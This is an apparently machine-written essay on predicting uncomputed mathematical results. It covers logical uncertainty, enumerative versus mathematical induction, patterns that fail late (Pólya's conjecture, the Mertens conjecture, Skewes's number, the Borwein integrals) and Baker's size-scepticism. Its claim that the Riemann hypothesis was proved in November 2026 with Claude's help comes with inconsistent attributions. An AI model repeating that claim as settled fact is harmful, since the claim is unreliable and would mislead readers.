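# Predicting uncomputed mathematical results from computed ones

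## What does it mean to predict a result nobody has computed?

Mathematicians often have firm expectations about results they have not worked out. They may expect a particular value, such as a distant entry in a table, or expect a general statement to be true without having a proof. These expectations usually rest on results that somebody has already computed.

The definition of pi determines its decimal digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), but nobody knows that digit, and nobody has a computer that could find it in a reasonable time. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) puts the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten, and most people would agree with him. He notes that no theorem supports this answer. Mathematicians have not proved that pi is normal in base ten, which would mean that all blocks of digits of the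 same length, including single digits, appear equally often in the long run. Even a proof of normality would leave the question open, because long-run frequencies don't determine any single digit. One in ten is sensible because the person answering has no reason to favour one digit over another.

A number used in this way is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The person or program that holds it is a bounded reasoner, with too little time and memory to work out every consequence of what it knows. An uncomputed result, such as the far digit of pi, is a value or truth that definitions and axioms fix but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from what one accepts. It differs from uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, which might remain even after a forecaster had drawn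 every possible conclusion from today's measurements. More time and memory would be enough to find the digit of pi.

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, argues that a mathematician can learn from a calculation even though its outcome was fixed all along. This is puzzling in Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures how surprising a signal is, because a deterministic computation on some data can never yield more information about the data than they already contain. Asvin G. replies that a mathematician who checks a special case is uncertain about a conjecture rather than about the data, and that she learns a lot from a calculation that raises her confidence in the conjecture from 50% to 95%. This seems right as a description of what mathematicians do, but it assumes that they can be 50% confident in a mathematical statement, which ordinary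 probability theory hardly allows.

### Why every theorem has probability 1

Yuan lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities to statements *coherent*. Write P(A) for the probability of a statement A.

- A logical truth has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any statements A and B.

Under these conditions, a reasoner who accepts the axioms must give every theorem probability 1. Suppose A is a theorem, and let T be the axioms its proof uses, joined into one statement. The reasoner accepts the axioms, so P(T) = 1. Because A follows from T, "A and T" is equivalent to T, so it also has probability 1. By the third condition, P(A) equals P(A and T) plus P(A and not T), which is 1 plus a number that cannot be negative. No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) = 1.

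The argument applies however long the proof is, so it covers both 2 + 2 = 4 and a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library. By the same reasoning, any statement that the axioms refute has probability 0. A long enough calculation would prove what the far digit of pi is, so one of its ten possible values must have probability 1 and the other nine must have probability 0. A credence of one in ten for each is therefore incoherent. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it accepts.

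A coherent reasoner must be certain about every statement that its axioms prove or refute, but may remain unsure about the rest. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Logical Induction*, a talk given at Cambridge, slightly overstates this requirement by concluding that probability theory demands a probability of 1 for every true mathematical claim and 0 for every false one, which no program could supply in general. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, by which a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the *models* of the axioms, the structures in which all the axioms hold. A statement that the axioms leave open, such as their own consistency, can be true in some models and false in others. Every digit of pi is the same in all models because its value is provable, so a coherent reasoner must be certain even of digits that nobody has calculated.

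Another difficulty concerns the use of computed results as evidence. The usual rule is that after learning evidence E, the new credence in a hypothesis H should be P(H and E) divided by P(E). If E is the outcome of a calculation, for instance that 100 is the sum of the primes 3 and 97, then E is a theorem and P(E) = 1. The new credence then equals the old one, so under this rule no calculation could change anyone's confidence in a conjecture.

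Mathematicians clearly learn from calculations. The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment under Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top sliced off, in terms of the height h and the radii r and R of the two circular ends. She is unsure of her algebra and gives the formula a credence of 50%. A friend then points out that when h = 0 the formula gives the correct area for an annulus, the flat ring between two circles. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. Suppose she had given a 10% chance to the formula being wrong but passing anyway. Her total credence in a pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and after the pass her credence in the formula should be 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. She already knew the area of an annulus, but she learned that her formula agreed with it, which she could have deduced from what she already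 had. Strictly, it is a theorem that her formula passes the test, and coherence requires a credence of 1 in any theorem. She reasoned well, but she could update only because she had broken this rule by giving the pass a credence of 0.6.

The traditional argument for following the rules of probability, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a person with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker would have to know a far digit of pi to exploit somebody's ignorance of it. Yuan describes a weaker requirement, which protects the reasoner only against bookmakers who compute efficiently. A process that meets this requirement is called a *logical inductor*.

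### Values, frequencies and universal claims

Predictions of uncomputed results come in three kinds, and evidence that is good for one may be poor for another.

Sometimes the reasoner predicts the next value of a sequence, such as the first digit of pi beyond those already computed. It may know the rule and lack only the time to run it. Or it may have only a table of values and must guess the rule too. Even then, the prediction can be right or wrong only if some definition determines the next value, because a finite list of numbers can continue in any way.

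A prediction can also be about a frequency over many values. Someone who sees no pattern in the digits of pi will expect about 100,000 sevens in the next million digits, give or take a few hundred. No single digit could show that this prediction was wrong, but a count of 150,000 sevens would.

Finally, universal claims are statements that every number, or every object of some kind, has a given property, such as "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes." A single exception makes a universal claim false, however far along it occurs.

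It is easy to confuse a prediction about the next case with a prediction about every case, but a person can be justifiably confident about the next case and have no confidence that a claim holds in every case. For example, take the claim that no whole number is a power of ten. Only seven of the first million whole numbers are exceptions (1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000), and the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the range grows. A person who knew only these frequencies and bet each time that the next number would not be a power of ten would almost always win, even though the claim is false and has infinitely many exceptions.

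### Two meanings of induction

Mathematicians use the word "induction" for a method of proof, while philosophers use it for a kind of inference that falls short of proof. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, reserves *enumerative induction* for the inference from particular instances to a generalisation: this A is F, that A is F, and so on, therefore all As are F. Mathematical induction proves that all numbers have a property by showing that the first number has it and that whenever a number n has it, n + 1 does too.

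The same statement can illustrate both kinds of induction. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are all squares. Somebody who stops there and concludes that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² has used enumerative induction. To prove the statement by mathematical induction, we first check that it holds for n = 1. We then assume that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 is (n + 1)², so the statement also holds for n + 1. This second step links every case to the next, which a list of checked cases doesn't do, however long it is.

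A universal claim implies each of its instances, so one false instance disproves it, however many others are true. True instances do not imply the claim. Paseau notes that arguing "if A then B; B; therefore A" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, the claim that every whole number is smaller than 10¹⁸ passes every test from 1 up to 10¹⁸ − 1 and fails at the next number. One can construct a similar claim for any limit. Successful tests prove a universal claim only when combined with something else, such as a theorem that no exception can lie beyond the checked range.

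A universal claim may also have consequences that go far beyond its checked cases. Pandey (2026), in *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner*, studies the statement that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of a prime and a member of a twin prime pair (two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). He has checked it for every even number up to 10¹⁴ and never needed a twin prime larger than 23,029. Yet if the statement holds for all even numbers, there must be infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. If there were only finitely many, adding them to primes would produce too few sums to cover all the even numbers, because primes become sparser as numbers grow.

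In practice, both the successes and the failures depend on a correct computation. Llorente-Saguer's *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) describes a program that tries to write each even number n as p + q, with p and q prime, by testing small values of p first and stopping at p = 10⁸. If the program found no pair for some n, he would have to run an exhaustive search before calling n a counterexample. He also warns that numbers too large for the machine's 64-bit format could make the program flag a false counterexample or skip a true one. After the first release he found two programming defects of a different kind, and he reran the whole range, up to 10¹³, with corrected code.

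### Goldbach's conjecture, the primes and the Riemann hypothesis

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 20 = 7 + 13. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which Llorente-Saguer still gave as the peer-reviewed record in September 2026. Their range is an *initial segment*, meaning all the cases from the first up to some limit. The conjecture remains unproved (Karazoupis, *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, preprint, 4 December 2026).

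Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a known rate. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to N is close to N/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, in the sense that their ratio tends to 1 as N grows. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, which is roughly one in 7 near a thousand, one in 41 near 10¹⁸ and one in 230 near 10¹⁰⁰. Yuan takes 1/ln N as a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime before anyone has tested it for divisors. Simple facts about the number can then change this credence. If a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is odd, the credence doubles to one in 115. If its last digit is 7, the credence rises to about one in 92, because large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and only four-tenths of numbers do. A complete test would change the credence to 0 or 1.

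The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how far the primes stray from this average. It is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. A *zero* is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The negative even numbers are called the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. These nontrivial zeros would then all lie on one vertical line in a diagram of the complex numbers. The first one above the horizontal axis is at a height of about 14.13. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2005) explains in a note on Riemann's manuscript that the closer the zeros lie to that line, the more regularly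 the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is also a universal claim, so a single nontrivial zero off the line would have refuted it. It became a theorem in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof. He found the proof with the AI model Claude, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

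## How can a pattern hold for millions of cases and then fail?

The claim that every whole number is smaller than 10¹⁸ holds for a great many numbers before it fails, but nobody would believe it, because the limit is part of the claim. In *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, Paseau (2021) sets aside such invented claims and considers only natural conjectures, which people proposed because they seemed true. A few of these have a first counterexample too large for any search through the numbers in order to have reached.

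These patterns fail for different reasons. A careful person could have predicted some of the failures, but the computed values contained no sign of the others.

### Too few small numbers

In 1988 the number theorist Richard Guy published a paper with 35 examples of patterns that appear in small cases, many of which then break down, according to a summary by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2008). Guy's explanation, which he called the "strong law of small numbers", is that "there aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them" (OEIS Wiki, *First strong law of small numbers*). Mathematicians study a huge number of sequences, and most begin with small whole numbers, so many unrelated sequences begin the same way.

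The best-known example is the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on it, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at the same spot inside. One point gives 1 region, since there are no lines. Two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number doubles with each added point up to five, but six points give 31 regions and seven give 57.

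We can see why by drawing the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses, so the total is 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Each pair of points gives one line, and each set of four points gives one crossing, where the diagonals of the four-sided figure they form meet. Five points give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions, and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

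The number of regions doubles at first because it equals the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that begins 1, n − 1. A whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and up to n = 5 the row has at most five entries, so the sum includes all of them. The row for n = 6 is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so the sum leaves out the final 1 and comes to 31 instead of 32. Five values were too few to distinguish doubling from a polynomial of degree four.

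MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives another of Guy's examples, in which the pattern lasts longer. The powers of √e, starting from 1/√e and each rounded up to a whole number, begin 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55. These are the first ten Fibonacci numbers (each after the second is the sum of the two before it). The next rounded power is 91, but the next Fibonacci number is 89. Here there seems to be no deeper connection. Fibonacci numbers grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step and powers of √e by about 1.649, and rounding hides the difference for the first ten terms.

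Small numbers can also mislead by hiding a pattern that holds for all later cases. The glossary entry *law of small numbers* includes Guy's restatement "Early exceptions eclipse eventual essentials." For instance, the claim that all primes are odd fails only at the first prime, 2.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2016), in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law*, warned against making too much of such examples. His warning seems fair, at least for the two failures above, because the doubling breaks down at the sixth term and the Fibonacci match at the eleventh, and a few more minutes of work would have exposed either. These failures are a good reason to distrust a pattern checked in only ten cases, but not obviously a reason to distrust one checked in ten million.

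### A hidden threshold

The integrals named after David and Jonathan Borwein keep the same value until a growing quantity passes a limit. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the integral at exactly π/2, as does including the corresponding factors with x/5, x/7, x/9, x/11 and x/13. Adding the factor with x/15 makes the integral smaller than π/2 by about 0.000000000023.

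The threshold applies to the sum of the fractions. The first five, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11, sum to about 0.8782. Adding 1/13 brings the total to 0.9551, and adding 1/15 brings it to 1.0218.

The integral is exactly π/2 as long as this sum is no greater than 1. A random walk shows why. The walk starts at 0 and takes one random step for each extra factor. The first step can be anything from −1/3 to 1/3, with all values equally likely, the second anything from −1/5 to 1/5, and so on. The integral equals π/2 times the probability that the walk finishes between −1 and 1. With steps up to 1/13, the walk can't get further than 0.9551 from 0, so the probability is exactly 1. With a seventh step, of up to 1/15, it can get as far as 1.0218. But to finish outside the range from −1 to 1, all seven steps must be close to their maximum in the same direction, and the probability of finishing there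 is only about one in 68 billion. The integral therefore falls short of π/2 by too little to show in ten decimal places.

Choosing fractions with a smaller sum delays the failure. With 1/101, 1/201, 1/301 and so on, the sum passes 1 only after about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms. The integral would equal π/2 in every case anyone could ever compute, but the general claim would be false.

### A rare coincidence

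Compare the numbers n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9. For n = 1 they are 10 and 131,081, which have no common factor greater than 1. The same is true for n = 2, n = 3 and every other n that a search could reach. The first exception is

n = 8424432925592889329288197322308900672459420460792433,

which has 52 digits.

The same problem with squares is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose some number divides both n² + 9 and (n + 1)² + 9. Then it also divides their difference, 2n + 1, and therefore 4(n² + 9) − (2n − 1)(2n + 1), which equals 37 for every n. Since 37 is prime, it is the only possible common factor greater than 1. It first appears at n = 18, where the two numbers are 333 = 9 × 37 and 370 = 10 × 37, and then at every 37th number after that.

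With cubes, a similar calculation leaves 547 as the only possible common factor, and the first exception is n = 533. With 17th powers, the corresponding number is a prime close to 8.9 × 10⁵¹. Each stretch of that many consecutive numbers contains one exception, and the first happens to fall near the end of the first stretch.

The computed cases show no sign of this as n grows, because each case before the exception is as clear a success as the one before it. However, someone who looked at squares and cubes would find exceptions almost at once and have good reason to expect them for 17th powers too. Algebra then locates the exception exactly, without any search.

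### Waves that seldom peak together

In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya was counting prime factors with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He noticed that, for every limit he tried, at least half the numbers up to that limit had an odd number of prime factors. (The limit must be at least 2, since 1 has no prime factors.) The pattern held up to 100 and then up to 1,500, and he conjectured that it always holds. *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (Baker, 2024) describes the episode as a particularly pure case of enumerative induction.

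Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the pattern eventually fails, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first failure is at 906,150,257. In the stretch of exceptions that begins there, numbers with an even count of prime factors outnumber those with an odd count by at most 829, out of more than 900 million.

A closely related conjecture lasts far longer. It concerns the Mertens function, M(x). Among the whole numbers up to x that are not divisible by any square greater than 1, M(x) is how many have an even number of prime factors minus how many have an odd number. Hurst (2026) recounts the conjecture's history in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*. In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that its size is always less than √x for x above 1. Robert von Sterneck extended the tables, eventually to selected values up to 5 million, and proposed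 that the size is less than half of √x for all x above 200. In 1963 Gerhard Neubauer found that von Sterneck's version fails near x = 7.76 × 10⁹. Mertens's version holds for every value computed so far, including all x above 1 up to 10¹⁶. Johnston and Trudgian (2025) report in *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* that the size of M(x) never exceeds 0.571√x from x = 33 up to that limit.

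Nevertheless, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985, without finding a single x at which it fails. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain the method. Odlyzko and te Riele argued by contradiction. The Mertens conjecture implies that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function is repeated. Under those two conditions, and with y standing for ln x, M(x)/√x is very nearly a sum of waves:

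2α₁ cos(γ₁y − ψ₁) + 2α₂ cos(γ₂y − ψ₂) + 2α₃ cos(γ₃y − ψ₃) + …

Each nontrivial zero above the horizontal axis gives one wave. The zero's height γ fixes how fast the wave oscillates, and the zero also determines the constants α and ψ. The first zero, at height 14.13, gives a wave that repeats whenever x grows by a factor of about 1.56 and contributes at most about 0.18. But the sum of the α's is infinite, so M(x)/√x would exceed 1 if enough waves peaked at the same place.

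The waves have different frequencies and rarely peak together. If thirty of them had to be within a tenth of a cycle of their peaks, each would satisfy this a fifth of the time, so all thirty would do so only about once in 10²¹ if they behaved independently. The waves also move with the logarithm of x rather than with x itself, which can push the failures of such conjectures much further out. For the logarithm to reach 10¹⁹, x must reach e^(10¹⁹), a number with more than four billion billion digits.

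Odlyzko and te Riele searched for a value of y that makes γ₁y − ψ₁, γ₂y − ψ₂ and so on all close to whole multiples of 2π. They turned this into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found suitable grid points with an algorithm published three years earlier. This showed that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, extended these figures to 1.826 and −1.837 using the same techniques on newer hardware.

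A theorem by János Pintz turns a suitable y into an upper bound on the first counterexample. With the 1985 data, this bound was e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Kim and Nguyen used better lattice algorithms to reduce it to e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), after a search that took barely half a day on one processor core. Johnston and Trudgian still gave this as the best bound in July 2026. The first counterexample is therefore between 10¹⁶ and a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits.

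Kim and Nguyen's bound also contradicts a prediction of where the first counterexample would be. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune had proposed, from the computed values of M(x)/√x, that the size of its peaks and troughs grows roughly like half the square root of ln ln ln x. At 10¹⁶ this formula gives about 0.57, which agrees well with the data. It reaches 1 at about e^(5.15 × 10²³), where Kotnik and van de Lune expected the first counterexample. The first counterexample actually comes earlier, and the predicted exponent was too large by a factor of at least 26,000. Kim and Nguyen say that this damages the formula's credibility. That may be too harsh, because at their bound the formula gives about 0.97, which is only slightly too low. The curve rises so slowly that a small error in its height moves the crossing point enormously, so a formula can fit all the computed values well and still be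 nearly useless for predicting when a limit will be passed.

### The primes against the logarithmic integral

The same kind of waves governs π(x), the number of primes up to x. The logarithmic integral li(x), which is the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, estimates π(x) much better than x/ln x does. It also always seems slightly too high. At x = 10¹⁰ there are 455,052,511 primes, and according to a table in Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races*, li(x) exceeds this by only about 3,100.

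Carl Friedrich Gauss checked that π(x) is less than li(x) for x up to 3,000,000 (Revers, 2025, *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*). Later computations have extended the check to 10¹⁹. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

Riemann's formula for counting primes explains both the long lead and its reversals. Apart from waves that come from the zeta zeros, li(x) estimates a total in which each prime counts as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, each cube as 1/3, and so on. As an estimate of the primes alone, it is therefore too high by about √x/ln x, mainly because of the squares. In units of this excess, π(x) − li(x) is about −1 plus the sum of the waves, so π(x) exceeds li(x) only when the waves add up to more than about 1. A zero at height γ contributes a wave that reaches about 2/γ, which is 0.14 for the first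 zero and 0.10 for the second. Even if the first twenty waves all peaked together, they would add up to only about 0.98.

Pólya's count behaves similarly. Up to n, the numbers with an odd count of prime factors outnumber those with an even count by about 0.68√n on average, and the actual lead oscillates around this average. Near 906 million the average lead is about 20,600, but for a short stretch the oscillations cancel all of it.

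Littlewood's proof did not show where the first reversal occurs. In 1933 Stanley Skewes proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it comes before 10^(10^(10³⁴)), now known as Skewes's number. He later proved a larger bound without that assumption. In 1966 Sherman Lehman found a practical method. He used a finite list of zeta zeros to estimate a weighted average of π(x) − li(x) over a narrow range. If the average is positive, π(x) must exceed li(x) somewhere in that range. Lehman found a reversal near 10¹¹⁶⁵ this way, te Riele found one near 6.66 × 10³⁷⁰ in 1987, and Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found one near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ about twelve years later.

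Nobody has proved that this last reversal is the first. Revers lists several earlier places where Bays and Hudson thought one might occur, including near 10¹⁷⁶ and 10²⁹⁸, although Granville and Martin find Bays and Hudson's reasons for expecting the first near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ compelling. Revers shows that near this point π(x) is greater than li(x) for more than 4.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ successive whole numbers. Even so, *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) noted that nobody could name one specific x at which this happens.

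### How often are the primes ahead?

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that π(x) exceeds li(x) with a *logarithmic density* of 0.00000026, or about one part in four million. Logarithmic density gives equal weight to the range from 10 to 100, the range from 100 to 1,000, and so on. It is the natural measure because the waves move with ln x. *Primes in prime number races* (Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance, 2018) showed that the density is the same when only prime values of x are counted.

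Rubinstein and Sarnak needed two assumptions, the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis ensures that all the waves are comparable in size to the constant −1. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would produce a wave that grows without limit in these units and eventually outweighs the primes' usual deficit. The Riemann hypothesis has been a theorem since November 2026.

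The linear independence hypothesis, which remains unproved, implies that no zero's height is the sum of two others, or any other combination of them with rational coefficients. If such relations existed, some waves would be locked together and might peak together more or less often than chance would suggest. Without them, *The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026) explains, the waves behave in the long run like independent random variables. One can then calculate how often their sum exceeds 1 as if each wave's position in its cycle had been chosen at random. Littlewood's proof that there are infinitely many reversals needs no unproved assumption, but the figure of 0.00000026 still depends on this one.

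Mathematicians are far from proving linear independence. It would imply that no zero is repeated, and they have proved even this for only some of the zeros. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an October 2026 preprint, from before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that more than 67.35% of the zeros are unrepeated and on the line.

A similar race reverses much earlier. Among the odd primes, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. This lead, known as Chebyshev's bias, first reverses at 26,861. Assuming linear independence and a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein and Sarnak found that the remainder-3 primes are ahead with a logarithmic density of about 0.9959. The proof that Rubinstein checked also covers this generalised hypothesis. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025)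 explains the bias without the independence assumption, but it weights the primes, so it does not replace the density for the ordinary count.

### What could the data have revealed?

The simplest warning about a short run of small numbers is that several different rules fit it. Looking at the values before rounding also helps. In the Fibonacci example, the power of √e is about 92% of the Fibonacci number at 8, 96% at 21 and 99% at 55. The rounded values gave ten matches, but the unrounded ones were rising relative to the Fibonacci numbers, and the pattern was clearly heading for failure.

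While the Borwein integrals stayed at exactly π/2, the sum of the fractions in them rose from 0.33 to 0.96. That rise was the warning, but a person would need some idea of why the pattern holds to suspect that the sum mattered and look at it. The 17th powers gave even less warning, since the only hints came from neighbouring cases with smaller exponents.

Slow waves can be detected by comparing the margin of success with the size of the fluctuations. Pólya's pattern almost failed within the range he checked. The odd and even counts were exactly equal at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586, so the pattern survived only because he asked for "at least half". In the Mertens conjecture, the values of M(x)/√x kept changing sign without settling down, and the failure of von Sterneck's stricter limit showed that the swings could get larger. The number of successes alone is a poor guide. *An analog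 of the Skewes number for twin primes* (2007) compares the number of twin primes with a similar integral and finds a reversal at 1,369,391. When the integral starts from 5 instead of 2, which lowers the estimate by a constant, the first reversal comes at 41.

The strongest warning came from theory. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the linear independence hypothesis contradicts both Pólya's conjecture and Mertens's. Anyone who thought the heights of the zeros were probably unrelated, as the hypothesis implies, had good reason to doubt both conjectures years before Haselgrove, Odlyzko and te Riele disproved them.

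## Do checked cases support a claim about all numbers?

Pólya's conjecture was false, but he may still have been right to count his 1,500 successes as evidence for it, just as a forecaster can have good evidence of rain on a day that stays dry. Philosophers who debate enumerative induction in mathematics agree that checked cases don't prove a universal claim, but disagree about whether they support it at all. Most of them accept enumerative induction in the sciences, so they are asking whether numbers differ from ravens or planets in a way that makes the inference fail.

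### Frege's objection to Mill

John Stuart Mill held that even the axioms of mathematics are truths of experience, resting on "superabundant and obvious evidence". Gottlob Frege attacked this view in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He observed that ordinary inductions often rely on all places and times being alike in themselves (quoted in Paseau). A chemist who repeats an experiment in another town expects the same result if the conditions are the same. But position in the number series, Frege wrote, "is not a matter of indifference like position in space". His examples, taken from Leibniz, were that 4 and 9 are squares, 8 is a cube, and 3 and 6 are triangular numbers (totals of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + …). He also thought it hard to find "even a single common property" of numbers that does not first need a proof (quoted in Baker 2025, *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*).

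*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) raises a related worry. Checking instances makes people more confident in a general statement, but each instance is a separate statement with its own reasons for being true, so the instances are not like repeated draws from an urn.

These points show that numbers vary, but ravens vary too, and a naturalist handles this by looking at ravens of different ages from different regions. If variety were the only problem, a mathematician could similarly check numbers of many different kinds.

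### Baker's argument from size

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that a mathematician cannot get a varied enough sample of numbers. He called a number *minute* if we could write it in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but no exponents of exponents. Minute numbers include 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe, and even 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. Baker later set out the argument in five steps, roughly as follows.

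1. Every case of an arithmetical conjecture that anyone can check concerns a minute number.
2. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and nobody can ever check any of them.
3. The size of numbers makes a difference to their properties.
4. Any sample of checked numbers is therefore biased.
5. Checked cases therefore give no support to a claim about all numbers.

For the third step, he compares the numbers from 200 to 300 with the hundred or so starting at 10¹⁰. No number in the lower range has more than eight prime factors, counted with repetition, but 10¹⁰ has twenty. Primes, squares and Fibonacci numbers are all rarer in the higher range.

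Baker objected that the checked numbers are a vanishingly small part of the whole and all come from one end of it. He did not think the infinity of the numbers was enough to make his case, since the laws of physics may also cover infinitely many events. His objection has the extreme implication that the record check of Goldbach's conjecture should not, by itself, make anyone even slightly more confident that it is true. Baker did allow other reasons for confidence in Goldbach. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) argues that he even endorses an inductive argument for it by the end of his paper, and keeps his official scepticism only through an unusually narrow idea of what induction is.

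The fourth step is doubtful if "small" means minute. Baker had one example of a pattern that might hold for all minute numbers and fail later, namely that li(x) is greater than π(x). The best bound he knew for the first reversal, in the case where the Riemann hypothesis is false, was too large to be minute. William D'Alessandro pointed out that a reversal is known to occur near 10³¹⁶, which is minute, so the example no longer works. The known upper bound on the first counterexample to the Mertens conjecture shows that it is minute too. This doesn't help the defender of induction much, because computers have checked only a tiny part of the minute numbers, and the Mertens conjecture holds throughout that part.

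### Are scientific samples any better?

Sean Walsh and Dan Waxman replied to Baker that scientists' samples are biased in a similar way, since everything we have observed is close to us in space and time compared with all there is. If that doesn't make induction about ravens worthless, having checked only small numbers should not do the same to induction about numbers.

Baker answers that the two kinds of bias differ because a raven's nearness depends on where the observer is, while a number's smallness doesn't depend on an observer at all. We also have reason to expect size to affect the properties of numbers, but no such reason to expect distance from us to affect ravens. Paseau sympathises with Walsh and Waxman but thinks their reply only shifts the burden of proof.

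Baker's second point seems to me the stronger, but it proves less than he needed in 2007. Size affects only some properties of numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but the first n odd numbers add up to n² however large n is. A sceptic needs some reason to think that size affects the property in a conjecture before discounting its checked cases. Such reasons exist for only some conjectures.

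### Initial segments and random points

Paseau asks readers to compare two bodies of evidence. In the first, someone has checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. In the second, someone who doesn't know why sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 has tested it at 4 × 10¹⁸ angles chosen at random from the full circle. He expects most people to find the second more convincing, because the angles come from the whole range.

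Nobody can sample at random from all the whole numbers with an equal chance for each. The chances must add up to one, but equal positive chances would add up to infinity, and chances of zero would add up to zero. A random sample with equal chances therefore has to stop at some limit, and it leaves out every number above it.

Random points are not always better evidence, either, because they can easily miss rare exceptions. Paseau also imagines testing part of the Riemann hypothesis at random complex numbers. The zeros of the zeta function are isolated points, so a random point would almost certainly miss all of them, and the test would succeed even if some zero lay off the critical line. Random sampling works better in the trigonometric case, where a false equation of that kind would fail at all but a few angles and so would be exposed quickly.

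Paseau uses the name *size-scepticism* for distrust of evidence from small numbers, and he separates three versions of it:

| Version | Complaint about the evidence | Parallel complaint about a vaccine trial on children under ten |
|---|---|---|
| c-scepticism (comparative) | Larger numbers are always better evidence | Older people are always better subjects |
| s-scepticism (small) | Numbers below some limit are unlike the rest | Young children react differently, so adults of any age would be better |
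| u-scepticism (unrepresentative) | The numbers all come from one range | The trial needs people of many ages |

Suppose "small" means below 10¹⁰⁰ and someone has checked ten billion numbers between 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰⁰. An s-sceptic would not object, since none of the numbers is small. A u-sceptic would still object that they all come from a single range. A c-sceptic would have preferred numbers between 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ and 4 × 10¹⁰⁰.

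Paseau argues against c-scepticism by measuring the support for a conjecture on a scale from 0 to 1 and assuming that each newly checked case adds some. If we check the numbers in order, the support keeps rising but can never pass 1, so after some point all the remaining cases that anyone could check would together add less than a thousandth, or any other small amount we choose. Almost all the support that checking could ever give therefore comes from an initial segment of the numbers, so larger numbers cannot always be better evidence.

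The other two sceptics can accept this and still say the levelling off begins far beyond any number a computer has reached. Baker in 2007 would have rejected the argument at the start, because he denied that a new case adds any support.

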